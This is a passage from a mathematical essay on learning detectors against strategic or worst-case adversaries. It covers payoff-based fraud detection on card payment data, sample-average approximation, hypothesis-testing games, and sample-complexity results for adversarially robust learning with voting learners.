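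That might suggest that the bank's prior knowledge is doing all the work, but it isn't. Go back to the fixed attacker and tell the bank exactly how attacks are distributed, leaving only the legitimate payments unknown. If attacks are spread evenly over $V$ and all payments are equally costly to get wrong, the best detector flags the vectors where legitimate payments are rare. Those could be any subset, so the VC dimension is still $|V|$. (If the bank knew the *ratio* of the two distributions at every vector, it would only have to choose a threshold on that ratio, and the VC dimension would be 1. But then it would already know nearly everything.)

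Best-responding attackers remove this difficulty because the formula for $\pi_G$ doesn't contain $P_0$. It also doesn't contain $p_a$, the $p_i$ or the false-alarm costs. All of these affect the optimal detector only through the choice of $G$, so the bank can train on samples without first estimating how legitimate payments are distributed. Reducing the dimension to $k$ requires both that the bank knows the attackers' payoffs and that the attackers maximise them.

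How much a defender knows about an attacker's payoffs depends on the setting. For card fraud, the amount of the payment is a sensible guess at what a thief gains. For an intruder on a company network, the defender may know very little. *Adversarial classification* (2018) drops the assumption that each side knows the other's payoffs and has the defender treat them as random quantities.

The two learners also have different goals. The detector $\pi_{G^*}$ protects the bank against fixed attackers as well, because an attacker who doesn't optimise can't make more than one who does. Dritsoula and colleagues recommend their equilibrium strategy partly because it limits the damage even from an automated script that nobody has tuned to the defender. So a bank facing fixed attackers with known payoffs could also learn just $k$ numbers and have the same guarantee.

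The equilibrium detector can do worse than necessary against fixed attackers, though. Suppose that in the three-vector example both types always use $x_1$, out of habit. The equilibrium detector then has a loss of 0.792, which is below the 1.132 it guarantees, but a detector that always flags only $x_1$ has a loss of 0.16. A learner facing these fixed attackers has to get close to 0.16, so it has to find out where the attacks are. No detector can do better than 1.132 against best-responding attackers, so a learner facing them only has to get close to 1.132. This lower standard is part of the reason that learning to detect best-responding attackers takes less data.

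Real banks presumably face some thieves who adapt and some who don't. Roussillon and Loiseau note that their results still hold if the bank subtracts the benefit of catching fixed attackers from the false-alarm cost at each vector, provided that the benefit never exceeds the cost. This condition is restrictive, because it means that a bank facing only the fixed attackers wouldn't flag anything. If fixed attackers use some vectors often enough to make them worth flagging on their account alone, the net cost at those vectors is negative, and step 2 of the proof fails because extra flags there save money. The bank then has to find out which vectors these are, and without further assumptions they could again be any subset of $V$.

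## How much data the payoff-based detector needs

If a bank knows what each type of attacker stands to gain, it has to learn only $k$ numbers, the allowances $G_1,\dots,G_k$. The best allowances depend on how legitimate customers behave and how common each type of attacker is, which the bank has to learn from past payments.

### Learning the allowances from a sample

The loss $B(G)$ is the average, over all payments, of a loss assigned to each payment. An attack by type $i$ has loss $G_i$, the amount the bank allows that type to make. A legitimate payment with vector $x$ has loss $C_{\text{fa}}(x)\pi_G(x)$, the average cost of false alarms on it.

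Roussillon and Loiseau replace this average with the average over the $m$ payments in a sample, a standard method called sample average approximation. Suppose the sample contains $a_i$ attacks by type $i$, and that its legitimate payments have vectors $x_j$. The bank then chooses the $G$ within the permitted range that minimises

$$\hat B(G)=\frac1m\Big[\sum_{i=1}^k a_iG_i+\sum_{j}C_{\text{fa}}(x_j)\,\pi_G(x_j)\Big].$$

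(Their Algorithm 1 maximises a payoff instead, and the printed version lacks the minus signs on both kinds of charge. Read literally, it would look for the largest loss.)

Each $\pi_G(x_j)$ is the largest of $k+1$ functions that are linear in $G$, so the minimisation is a linear program. Its size depends on the number of payments in the sample, not on $|V|$. The bank only needs the false-alarm cost and the attackers' payoffs for the legitimate payments it has seen.

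The bank only has to count the past attacks of each type, because the formula doesn't use their features. That makes sense for this kind of attacker, since thieves chose last year's feature vectors in response to last year's detector. But the bank needs to know each attack's type, and most fraud data is labeled only "fraud" or "legitimate". With several types, someone would have to work out what each thief was after.

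### How often the sample gives the exact optimum

Let $p_m$ be the probability that every minimiser of $\hat B$ is also a minimiser of $B$. Roussillon and Loiseau's Theorem 2 is that

$$\limsup_{m\to\infty}\frac1m\log(1-p_m)<0.$$

So for some $c>0$, the chance of failing to find the exact optimum is at most $e^{-cm}$ once the sample size $m$ is large enough. This is surprising because the error in a sample average shrinks only as $1/\sqrt m$.

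Shapiro and Homem-de-Mello prove the general result behind the theorem in *On Rate of Convergence of Optimal Solutions of Monte Carlo Approximations* and illustrate it with the median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. If each draw is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the sample median is exactly 0 unless at least half the draws are 1 or at least half are −1. With 100 draws, that happens in fewer than one sample in a thousand. If the draws are instead uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the sample median of 100 draws is typically off by about 0.1 and practically never exactly 0.

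The bank's problem is like the first case. Because $V$ is finite, the graph of $B$ consists of flat facets, and if there is a single best $G$, it lies at a corner. Sampling noise tilts the facets a little, but the same corner stays lowest unless a facet tilts past the horizontal. That requires some average to be wrong by a fixed amount, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of examples.

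The theorem doesn't give $c$ or the required sample size, because both depend on the distribution, which the bank doesn't know. *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming* (Shapiro, 2003) gives the approximation $c\approx 1/(2\kappa)$ for problems with a unique optimum. Each of a finite set of directions leading away from the optimum has a ratio, the variance of the slope in that direction divided by the square of its mean. The condition number $\kappa$ is the largest of these ratios.

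In the earlier example with three vectors and two types, the best allowances were $(3,4)$ and the minimum loss was 1.132. The hardest error to rule out is setting the allowance for type 1 too low, because the loss then rises by only about 0.023 per unit, while its slope varies from payment to payment with a standard deviation of 0.37. This gives $\kappa\approx 270$. A sample of 100 payments misses the exact optimum roughly 30% of the time, one of 1,000 about 3% and one of 2,000 about 0.4%.

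In most of those failures, the bank ends up at the neighbouring corner $(2,4)$, where the loss is 1.155, only 2% above the minimum. A gentle slope makes the wrong corner easy to choose, but it also keeps the extra loss small. Roussillon and Loiseau acknowledge that $c$ can be arbitrarily small when the loss is nearly flat around the optimum, so no sample size guarantees an exact answer for every game. It is more useful for a bank to know how many payments it needs to get close to the minimum loss.

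### A bound without the number of vectors

For such cases, Roussillon and Loiseau use a worst-case rate of $1/\sqrt m$ for the expected loss, which they say depends only on the variance of the charges at the optimum. The corresponding result in Shapiro's account applies to the *estimated* minimum loss, when the optimum is unique and the sample is large. A guarantee for a given sample size has to cover every $G$ the bank might choose, because the bank picks the one that looks best on the sample.

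The pseudo-dimension provides this. The functions $\pi_G$ have pseudo-dimension at most $k$, and a small extension of the same argument, which isn't in the paper, shows that the charges do too. A legitimate payment's charge is below a cut-off when every $G_i$ exceeds some number, while an attack's charge is above a cut-off when one particular $G_i$ exceeds some number. Both conditions describe orthants, and swapping "above" and "below" for the attacks doesn't affect whether a set can be shattered. The bound from Dütting and colleagues then shows that a sample of order $(H_{\max}/\varepsilon)^2(k+\ln(1/\delta))$ is enough, where $H_{\max}$ is now the largest possible charge. With this many examples, the chosen $\hat G$ has $B(\hat G)\le B(G^*)+2\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The detector's true loss against best-responding attackers is never more than $B(\hat G)$, so it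 is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

The formula no longer depends on the number of vectors. If no charge exceeds 1, there are two types, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and all constants are set to 1, it gives 50,000 examples. With a dimension of $2^{30}$, as for a fixed attacker and 30 yes/no features, it gives about ten trillion. Shapiro derives a similar estimate by a different route, in which the sample size grows linearly with the number of parameters (apart from a logarithm) and a variance replaces $H_{\max}^2$.

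The difference between a variance and a maximum matters a great deal for the card payments. The largest payment is 25,691.16 euros, so the allowance, and with it the charge for an attack, could be that high. With $k=1$ and all 284,807 payments, the formula gives an ε of about 96 euros per payment. If a false alarm costs 0.6% of the payment, a bank that flags everything loses only about 0.53 euros per payment. The general bound is therefore useless here, and it is better to analyze the problem directly.

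### The card data as a sorting exercise

In the card-payment game, a false alarm costs $\ell A$ and the detector flags a payment of $A$ euros with probability $\max(0,1-G/A)$. The charge for a legitimate payment is therefore $\ell\max(0,A-G)$, and with $a$ frauds in the sample the bank minimises

$$m\hat B(G)=aG+\ell\sum_j\max(0,A_j-G).$$

Raising $G$ by one euro adds $a$ to this and subtracts $\ell$ for every legitimate payment above $G$. The minimum occurs when $a/\ell$ legitimate payments lie above $G$, which is the sample version of the earlier quantile condition.

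So the bank can sort its legitimate payments from largest to smallest and count down, instead of solving a linear program. With 490 frauds, it stops at about the 81,667th payment if $\ell=0.006$ and the 6,622nd if $\ell=0.074$. Judging by Roussillon and Loiseau's trained detectors, those payments are roughly 70 and 630 euros.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of frauds. If the 490 frauds are independent draws, their number has a standard deviation of about 22, or 4.5%, and the stopping point moves in proportion. For $\ell=0.006$, this makes the share of legitimate payments above $G$ uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points. The randomness of the legitimate amounts adds less than 0.1 points. The bank ignores what the frauds looked like, but it still needs enough of them to estimate how common they are. Estimating the fraud rate to within 10% takes around 100 frauds, or about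 58,000 payments. A sample of 1,000 payments has an 18% chance of containing no fraud, in which case a bank using the formula would pass every payment up to the largest it has seen.

A moderate error in $G$ adds little loss. The slope of the loss is zero at the optimum, so if legitimate amounts are spread smoothly, the extra loss grows with the square of the error in $G$. The extra loss therefore shrinks roughly as $1/m$, faster than the worst-case rate. Roussillon and Loiseau also see faster convergence than $1/\sqrt m$ in many of their simulations.

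None of this tests whether the detector would catch real thieves. Roussillon and Loiseau replace every fraud in the dataset with a model attacker who knows the detector and maximises the amount. They use only the number of real frauds, 490, and only one of the 30 features, the amount. They present the game as an illustration, not as something a bank could deploy. Checking the detector against the recorded frauds wouldn't answer the question either, because those thieves were facing whatever detectors banks had in September 2013. The experiment does show that the bank can compute the detector from real customer data, but finding out whether thieves would behave as the model predicts would require putting the detector into use.

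### Simulated games

The true distribution behind the card data is unknown, so Roussillon and Loiseau measure accuracy on artificial games where they can compute the optimum. Their score is the minimum loss as a percentage of the trained detector's loss, so 100% is perfect.

One game imitates the card payments, with amounts in whole euros from 0 to 25,691. Training uses 300 random samples of each size. With 5,000 payments, the average score is close to 100%, but training finds the exact optimum only about a fifth of the time, except at the lowest false-alarm cost. That fits the shortage of frauds, since 5,000 payments contain eight or nine at the card data's fraud rate. At the lowest cost, $\ell=0.001$, false alarms matter so little that the best detector flags everything. The exact optimum is easiest to find there, but the average score is lowest, because a sample with slightly too few frauds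 leads to a completely different detector.

With 284,807 payments, they find the exact optimum every time. But the artificial amounts follow a binomial distribution with mean 88, so nearly all of them lie between 50 and 125 euros, and a single one-euro step can cover more than 3% of payments. Real amounts are in cents and far more spread out, so on real data the bank can expect to land near the best $G$, but probably not exactly on it.

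Another game tests a larger number of features. It has four types of attacker and 19 yes/no features, which make 524,288 possible vectors. Each payoff and false-alarm cost is a random number between 10 and 20, and attacks make up 10% of the total. Across 200 runs for each sample size, the trained detector never finds the exact optimum, because the best allowances equal the payoffs of particular vectors that a small sample is unlikely to contain. Its scores are still nearly perfect with only 100 examples, which Roussillon and Loiseau regard as a striking illustration that $|V|$ doesn't matter.

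A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, makes this result less striking. A defender who passes everything lets each type of attacker gain almost 20, for a loss of about 2. Flagging hardly reduces this loss, because legitimate users are nine times as common as attackers and a false alarm loses the defender 15 on average. With four equally common types, the minimum loss is about 1.97. A detector that passes everything would therefore score around 98% without any training, so a high score in this game is weak evidence about how much data the method needs. The pseudo-dimension argument better supports the claim that the number of vectors doesn't matter.

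### Observations per decision

So far, "examples" has meant past payments that the bank trains on. The number of observations the detector sees before making *one* decision is a separate quantity. For instance, a bank might watch an account for $n$ payments before deciding whether a thief has taken it over.

Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019) analyse this second quantity in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*. A normal user produces $n$ independent observations from a distribution $p$. An attacker picks a distribution $q$ from a set $Q$, at a cost $c(q)$, and produces $n$ independent observations from $q$. The attacker maximises the probability of passing minus the cost, and the defender minimises the probability of a missed attack plus a constant times the probability of a false alarm. The defender knows $p$, $Q$ and the costs from the start, so there is no training.

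Suppose one option, $q^*$, is cheaper than all the others. With many observations, the defender will almost certainly catch the attacker anyway. An expensive disguise then gains the attacker next to nothing, so in equilibrium the attacker's choice moves towards $q^*$ as $n$ grows. Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that the defender's error falls exponentially in $n$, at the same rate as against a fixed attacker who always uses $q^*$. If the defender instead has to keep false alarms below a set limit, the rate at which missed attacks disappear is the relative entropy

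$$D(p\|q^*)=\sum_i p(i)\log\frac{p(i)}{q^*(i)},$$

again the same as for the fixed attacker.

Both results require the attacker's options to be far enough from normal behaviour. Every $q$ in $Q$ must satisfy $D(q\|p)>D(q\|q^*)$, meaning that it resembles $q^*$, the attack the attacker would choose if there were no detector, more than it resembles a normal user. For example, suppose each observation is 0 or 1, and normal users produce a 1 half the time. The attacker can choose any frequency of 1s from 0.6 to 0.9, and would choose 0.9 if there were no detector. The condition fails because 0.6 is closer to normal than to 0.9. In Yasodharan and Loiseau's simulation of this case, the error falls exponentially at a rate of about 0.032 per observation, compared with 0.111 against an attacker who always uses 0.9. Ignoring slower-changing factors, cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes about 144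 observations instead of 42.

The proof shows that, for every number of observations $n$, the equilibrium error is at least as high as the error against a fixed attacker who uses the cheapest option. Adaptation therefore never reduces the number of observations needed compared with that attacker. Best-responding attackers reduce only the amount of training data needed.

The two quantities interact when the defender must learn what normal behaviour looks like. In *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, Barni and Tondi (2013) give the defender $m$ training observations from a normal source and $n$ observations to judge. Their attacker, who is closer to a worst-case evader, starts with a sequence from another source and may alter it up to a fixed limit. The defender must make the false-alarm probability fall exponentially in $n$ for any normal source.

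If $m$ grows more slowly than $n$, the defender eventually passes everything, because there is too little training data to justify a flag at such a strict standard. If $m$ grows faster than $n$, the defender eventually does as well as if the normal distribution were known. Barni and Tondi prove that at any fixed ratio of $m$ to $n$, some attack sources that the defender could detect reliably with full knowledge can't be detected reliably with training data, however long both sequences become. Their result holds for any limit on the alterations, including a limit of zero, where the attacker can't change anything, so the defender would need the extra training data even if nobody adapted.

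## The case that worst-case evasion costs no extra examples

A defender who doesn't know what attackers stand to gain can't predict which behaviour they will choose. The cautious alternative is to plan for the worst-case evader, who may use any vector in the reachable set $N(x)$. This seems to require more data than training an ordinary detector, because the detector has to classify every reachable vector for each payment correctly instead of one, and the training sample contains only one of them.

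Early results suggested the same, and until 2026 the best general bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Two proofs that year reduced it to the bound for ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, for learners that may output a vote among rules instead of a single rule from the class.

### A VC dimension for evasion

Cullina and colleagues were the first to try to measure how many extra examples worst-case evasion requires. For each starting vector, a detector may flag every vector the evader can reach, pass every one, or flag some and pass others. If it flags some and passes others, the evader can always find one that the detector gets wrong, so the detector fails there whatever the label is. Each detector therefore defines a rule that gives every starting vector one of three values (flag, pass or "always wrong"), and these rules form the induced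 class.

The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled examples on which the induced class can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. If it equals $D$, then robust ERM, which picks the rule with the fewest robust errors on the sample, needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{D\log(D/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples. So evasion could only require much more data if $D$ were much larger than $d$.

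A linear rule flags a payment when a weighted sum of its $n$ features exceeds a cut-off, and the ordinary VC dimension of these rules is $n+1$. Cullina and colleagues prove that evasion does not raise this dimension when the evader can add to the features any vector from a set $B$ that is closed, convex and symmetric around zero. The adversarial VC dimension is then $n+1-\dim V_B$, where $V_B$ is the largest linear subspace inside $B$, and $\dim V_B$ is the number of independent directions in which the evader can move without limit. If the evader's moves are limited in every direction, as in the usual model for images, the dimension stays at $n+1$.

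The weights can be scaled so that the evader can change the weighted sum by at most 1. The detector withstands the evader on an example exactly when the sum is on the correct side of the cut-off by more than 1. This margin is a linear function of the $n$ weights and the cut-off, so the margins on any set of examples lie in a space of at most $n+1$ dimensions, just as they do without an evader. Some pattern of errors is therefore impossible on any set of more than $n+1$ examples.

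The dimension can also fall. Suppose payments have two features and the evader can change one of them without limit. Any linear rule that gives this feature some weight is useless, because the evader can cross its boundary from anywhere. Only rules that use only the other feature remain, so the dimension drops from 3 to 2.

The VC dimension can rise under evasion. Suppose there are two whole-number features and a class of detectors that each flag exactly one vector. No detector flags two vectors, so the ordinary VC dimension is 1. Now suppose the evader can change each feature by at most 1, and there are two legitimate payments, at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$.

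| Vector the detector flags | Payment at $(-1,1)$ | Payment at $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | Correct | Correct |
| $(0,1)$ | Error | Correct |
| $(1,0)$ | Correct | Error |
| $(0,0)$ | Error | Error |

All four patterns occur, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least 2. With $n$ features, the same construction shatters $n$ payments while the ordinary VC dimension stays at 1.

However, a larger $D$ only weakens the upper bound; it doesn't prove that a learner needs more examples. In this case the learner needs no extra examples, because a detector that flags a single vector misses every attack, so a detector that passes everything does at least as well on any distribution. In their preprint, Cullina and colleagues took the example to show that an evader can slow learning down. *PAC-learning in the presence of adversaries*, the conference version by Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, drops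 that claim and leaves open whether an evader can increase the sample complexity at all.

### A class that defeats every proper learner

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) answered the question a year later in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. They built a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn against an evader, however many examples it gets. This holds even in the realizable case, where some rule in the class makes no robust errors.

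In terms of fraud, every example in the construction is an attack, and each detector flags everything except a few vectors, called holes. A thief evades the detector if a hole is within reach.

The smallest version has three starting vectors, $A$, $B$ and $C$, whose reachable sets don't overlap. Each of the three detectors, $h_A$, $h_B$ and $h_C$, has one hole, near the vector it is named after. Attacks start from two of the three vectors with equal probability, but the bank doesn't know which two. The detector whose hole is near the unused vector is perfect.

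Suppose the bank sees one attack, from $A$. It can rule out $h_A$, but nothing in the sample helps it choose between $h_B$ and $h_C$. It will choose wrongly half the time, and then half of all attacks get through, so the expected robust error is 1/4.

For a sample of $m$ attacks, Montasser and colleagues use $3m$ starting vectors. The class has one detector for each way of choosing $m$ of them, with a hole near each chosen vector. Attacks start from $2m$ of the vectors, all equally likely. A sensible learner picks a detector whose holes are near vectors it hasn't seen, but on average at least half of those vectors are in use. At least $m/2$ of the $m$ holes are therefore near vectors in use, and the expected error is again at least

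$$\frac{m/2}{2m}=\frac14 .$$

An error can't exceed 1, so an average of 1/4 means that, for at least one choice of the $2m$ vectors, the error is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

A learner with many more than $m$ examples would see nearly all the vectors in use and do well. To prevent this, Montasser and colleagues built one such group of vectors and detectors for every $m$. Detectors from one group pass all the starting vectors of the other groups, so they don't help there. So for every sample size, the learner fails on some distribution.

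The VC dimension stays at 1 because no two detectors in a group share a hole. If two vectors are holes of the same detector, they pass together or not at all. If they are holes of different detectors, they never both pass. Either way, at least one pattern is missing. (Pairs from different groups need a few more cases, with the same result.)

Each of these detectors makes no errors on unaltered attacks from its own group. The detectors differ only at vectors that never appear in the sample, so the sample helps very little. Because all the examples are attacks, the failure also doesn't depend on counting legitimate payments as evaders.

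In practice, adversarial training often produces models that classify altered versions of their training images correctly but do much worse on altered versions of new images. Montasser regards the failure of proper learning as the theoretical counterpart of this overfitting, though the construction behind that failure is far more artificial than an image classifier.

### When only a few vectors are within reach

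With $m=10$, the construction puts a hole near each starting vector for each of about 10 million detectors, so the evader must be able to reach at least that many vectors from each starting vector. If no reachable set contains more than $k$ vectors, the construction works only for $m$ up to the order of $\log k$. Montasser and colleagues conclude that proper learners sometimes need at least $\log k$ times as many examples.

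They don't need many more than that. Idan Attias, Aryeh Kontorovich and Yishay Mansour first proved a bound for robust ERM that grew as $k\log k$. According to Montasser, they later reduced it to $d\log k/\varepsilon$ in the realizable case, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors.

Sauer's lemma shows where the logarithm comes from. Together, $m$ examples have at most $mk$ vectors within reach, on which the class produces at most $(emk/d)^d$ patterns of flags and passes. The flags and passes on these vectors determine which examples the evader can spoil. To shatter the examples, the induced class needs $2^m$ patterns of errors, so

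$$2^m\le\left(\frac{emk}{d}\right)^d,$$

which limits $m$ to the order of $d\log k$. With $d=1$ and 10 million reachable vectors, the adversarial VC dimension is at most 29.

This guarantee is good enough for a bank whose thieves can only adjust a payment in whole euros. With continuous features, though, $k$ is infinite, so the bound puts no limit on the number of examples needed.

### The exponential bound of 2019

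Montasser and colleagues also showed that improper learners can succeed for every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the reachable sets are. Their learner runs robust ERM on many small subsets of the sample and combines the resulting rules by boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong. It outputs a majority vote of these rules that makes no robust errors on the sample.

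A vote among enough rules could fit almost any sample, so this alone doesn't guarantee much. The guarantee comes from thinning out the vote until a small part of the sample is enough to reconstruct it. If $s$ examples determine a detector that makes no robust errors on the whole sample, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true robust error is at most

$$\frac{s\ln m+\ln(1/\delta)}{m-s}.$$

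The reasoning is the same as for a finite class, with the $m^s$ possible choices of examples in place of the $N$ rules.

How far the vote can shrink depends on the dual VC dimension $d^*$. This is the largest number of rules such that, for every subset of them, there is a vector that the rules in the subset flag and the rest pass. Montasser and colleagues shrink the vote to about $d^*$ rules, each trained on about $d$ examples, so $s$ is of order $d\,d^*$. The sample complexity is then about $d\,d^*/\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

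For linear rules, $d^*$ is about as large as $d$. In general it can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$, so with $d=10$ the product $d\,d^*$ could be as high as 20,470. Montasser and colleagues asked whether a different analysis or improper learner could make the bound linear in $d$.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner made progress by relaxing the goal. They compared a detector facing one evader with the best rule facing a slightly stronger one. Even with this easier goal, their best bound on the number of examples needed grew with the number of features.

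### Why a vote can succeed where a single rule fails

In the example with three starting vectors, no two of $h_A$, $h_B$ and $h_C$ share a hole. At least two of the three therefore flag any given vector, so the bank can get a detector with no holes by taking their majority vote. A proper learner can't output this detector because it isn't in the class.

The same idea works more generally. Suppose the evader had to choose one reachable vector $\varphi(x)$ in advance for each starting vector $x$. The bank would then face an ordinary learning problem with $\varphi(x)$ in place of $x$. In the realizable case, robust ERM correctly classifies every vector within reach of the training examples, including each $\varphi(x)$, so by the ordinary theory its average error at $\varphi(x)$ is at most about $d/m$.

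A real evader chooses a vector after seeing the detector. If the bank uses a single rule, the evader can look for vectors that this rule gets wrong, which may be different for every sample the bank might have drawn. But to beat a vote, the evader needs one vector that about half of the rules get wrong. Since the same vector has to work against many rules at once, the evader is almost as constrained as one who has to choose $\varphi(x)$ before seeing the detector.

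Montasser expresses this as a difference in the order of two operations. Let $\hat h_S$ be the rule that robust ERM picks from a random sample $S$ of size $m$. Then, ignoring logarithms,

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{z\in N(x)}\Pr_S\big[\hat h_S(z)\ne y\big]\Big]\ \text{is at most of order}\ \frac dm,$$

whereas

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\Pr_S\big[\text{some } z\in N(x)\text{ has }\hat h_S(z)\neq y\big]\Big]$$

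can stay above a fixed constant however large $m$ is. The evader in the upper formula picks $z$ before the random draw of the rule, and the evader in the lower one picks it afterwards.

The bank has only one sample, so it can't train rules on many independent ones. Montasser's learner uses bagging, an old technique that creates new samples by drawing from the existing one with replacement. It trains a robust ERM on each new sample and takes a majority vote. In the realizable case, the vote's robust error is of order

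$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is the ordinary rate, and neither $d^*$ nor the size of the reachable sets appears in it. It therefore also removes the $\log k$ from the bound of Attias and colleagues and the dependence on the number of features from that of Ashtiani and colleagues.

### The leave-one-out proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same bound a little later, with a proof that needs only counting and Sauer's lemma. Their method, binomial bagging, trains one rule on every subset of the sample. For each subset $A$ of the $m$ examples, $h_A$ is the rule that robust ERM picks from the examples in $A$. The final detector flags a vector if at least half of the $2^m$ rules do. (Running robust ERM $2^m$ times is hopeless in practice, but a random selection of subsets is enough.)

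Suppose some rule in the class makes no robust errors on the sample. Now remove example $i$, build the vote from the other $m-1$ examples, and check whether an evader starting from $x_i$ could beat it. Do this for every $i$, and let $q$ be the number of examples on which the vote fails. The claim is that

$$q\le 60d,$$

however large the sample is and whatever the reachable sets are.

For each of the $q$ failures, the vote built without example $i$ misclassifies some vector $z_i\in N(x_i)$. We fix one such vector for each failure and call it the witness. The witnesses are used only in the proof, and the learner never has access to them. The proof depends on how the rules $h_A$ classify each $z_i$.

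If $A$ contains example $i$, then $h_A$ classifies $z_i$ correctly. Robust ERM makes no robust errors on its training examples because a perfect rule exists, and $z_i$ is within reach of one of those examples.

If $A$ omits example $i$, then $h_A$ may be wrong at $z_i$. When example $i$ is missing, the vote is taken over exactly the rules from the $2^{m-1}$ subsets that omit $i$. Since that vote is wrong at $z_i$, at least half of those rules are wrong there, which accounts for at least $2^{m-2}$ subsets, or a quarter of all $2^m$.

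**Many subsets make many errors.** Each witness fools at least a quarter of the rules, so the average rule is wrong at no fewer than $q/4$ witnesses. Let $g$ be the share of subsets whose rules are wrong at $q/5$ witnesses or more. These rules are wrong at no more than $q$ witnesses each, and the others at fewer than $q/5$, so

$$\frac q4\le g\,q+(1-g)\frac q5,$$

which gives $g\ge 1/16$. At least $2^m/16$ subsets therefore produce a rule with $q/5$ or more errors.

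**No error pattern with many errors can occur often.** Each rule produces a pattern of right and wrong answers on the $q$ witnesses. Let $M$ be the number of different patterns that the class can produce. The labels $y_i$ are fixed, so counting patterns of errors is the same as counting patterns of flags. If $q\ge d$, Sauer's lemma gives

$$M\le\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d .$$

At least $2^m/16$ subsets produce patterns with $q/5$ or more errors. Since there are only $M$ patterns, some pattern with that many errors must come from at least $2^m/(16M)$ subsets.

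But a rule can be wrong at $z_i$ only if its subset omits example $i$. To produce the pattern, a subset has to omit *every* example whose witness the pattern gets wrong, and there are at least $q/5$ of those. No more than $2^{m-q/5}$ subsets do so. Putting the two counts together,

$$\frac{2^m}{16M}\le 2^{m-q/5},\qquad\text{so}\qquad 2^{q/5}\le 16M\le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d .$$

The left-hand side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right-hand side only as a power of $q$, so $q$ can't be very large. Setting $q=xd$ and taking the $d$-th root of both sides gives $2^{x/5}\le 16^{1/d}\,ex\le 16ex$. At $x=60$, the left-hand side is $2^{12}=4096$ and the right-hand side is about 2,610, and the gap widens for larger $x$. Hence $q\le 60d$. If $q<d$, the bound already holds, and if $d=0$, the class has only one rule, which must be the perfect one.

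The constant 60 is a convenient round number, not the best possible. For large $d$, the factor $16^{1/d}$ is close to 1, so the same inequality gives about $33d$.

In the class with the holes, a rule with many holes near the training examples can be the output for only a tiny fraction of the subsets, because those subsets must leave out every example near the holes. The vote therefore has to include many different rules, and it fails at a vector only if a large share of them are wrong there.

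### From the sample to future payments

To turn this into a statement about new payments, imagine drawing $m+1$ examples and training on all but one. Since the draws are independent and from the same distribution, it makes no difference which one is left for testing. The probability that the vote fails on it is the average of the leave-one-out failures, so the expected robust error is at most

$$\frac{60d}{m+1}.$$

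With $d=1$, about 6,000 examples bring the error rate down to 1%. On the class with the holes, a proper learner can't reliably get its error rate below 12.5%, no matter how many examples it is trained on.

An average over samples still allows an occasional very bad one. Hanneke and Shaeiri deal with this by building a separate vote from the first $t$ examples, for each $t$ from about $m/4$ to $m-1$, and taking a majority vote among these votes. Example $t+1$ is a fresh test for the vote built from the first $t$, which lets them show that the average robust error of all these votes is small with high probability. If the final vote is wrong at some vector, at least half of the separate votes are wrong there too, so its robust error is at most twice their average. The result is

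$$m=O\!\left(\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

which matches the ordinary sample complexity. No learner can improve on it by more than a constant factor for all reachable sets, because $N(x)=\{x\}$ gives ordinary learning.

### When every rule makes errors

Fraud detection is an agnostic problem, where even the best rule makes robust errors. The proof above fails here because $h_A$ may misclassify points that an attacker can reach from the examples it was trained on. Hanneke and Shaeiri replace the exact statement with a comparison between the examples in a subset and those outside it.

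Let $p_i$ be the share of rules trained without example $i$ that are wrong at $z_i$, where $z_i$ is now the reachable vector that fools the most of them. Let $r$ be the number of robust errors that the best rule makes on the whole sample. If $A$ is a random subset that includes each example with probability 1/2, then the expected number of errors $h_A$ makes at the witnesses is

- exactly $\frac12\sum_i p_i$ for the examples outside $A$, and
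- at most $r/2$ for the examples in $A$, because $h_A$ does at least as well on them as the best rule for the whole sample, which makes half of its errors there on average.

The difference between these numbers measures how well a rule can match its errors to a random division of the sample. A class of VC dimension $d$ can't do this well, and standard theory limits the expected difference to the order of $\sqrt{dm}$. Therefore

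$$\sum_i p_i\le r+O(\sqrt{dm}).$$

Dividing by $m$ gives an average excess of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, which is below ε once $m$ is of order $d/\varepsilon^2$.

A simple majority vote fails on example $i$ when $p_i$ is 1/2 or more, so its error could be up to twice the average of the $p_i$. That is harmless when the best possible error is zero, but otherwise the bank could end up with twice that error. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead let the learner choose what share of the rules must agree before the detector flags a vector. If the learner picked this share at random between 0 and 1, the probability of a robust error on example $i$ would be exactly $p_i$. So at least one fixed share has an error no higher than the average of the $p_i$, and the learner can look for it on a held-out third of the sample.

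Further refinement turns this into the sharper agnostic bound given earlier for ordinary learning, with the best rule's robust error in place of its plain error $L^*$. Montasser's agnostic bound, which comes from a general method for converting realizable learners into agnostic ones, is larger by a logarithmic factor.

### Conditions on the result

To use robust ERM, the bank has to know the reachable sets. If thieves can change more than the bank assumed, the theorem gives no guarantee against them. The theorem does allow different reachable sets for attacks and legitimate payments, although Hanneke and Shaeiri don't discuss this. Each step of the leave-one-out proof still works if only attacks can change, so the result also covers a bank that doesn't want to treat its customers as evaders.

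The learner also has to be free to output a vote. A bank might prefer a single rule that its staff can read, and for some classes a single rule is good enough. A majority vote among thresholds on the amount, for example, is just the median threshold. Hanneke and Shaeiri extend this to any class in which, for every collection of rules, some single rule agrees with the majority wherever fewer than a fraction $1/k_p$ of the collection disagree. In the realizable case, a proper learner then needs on the order of

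$$\frac{k_p\,d\log k_p+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

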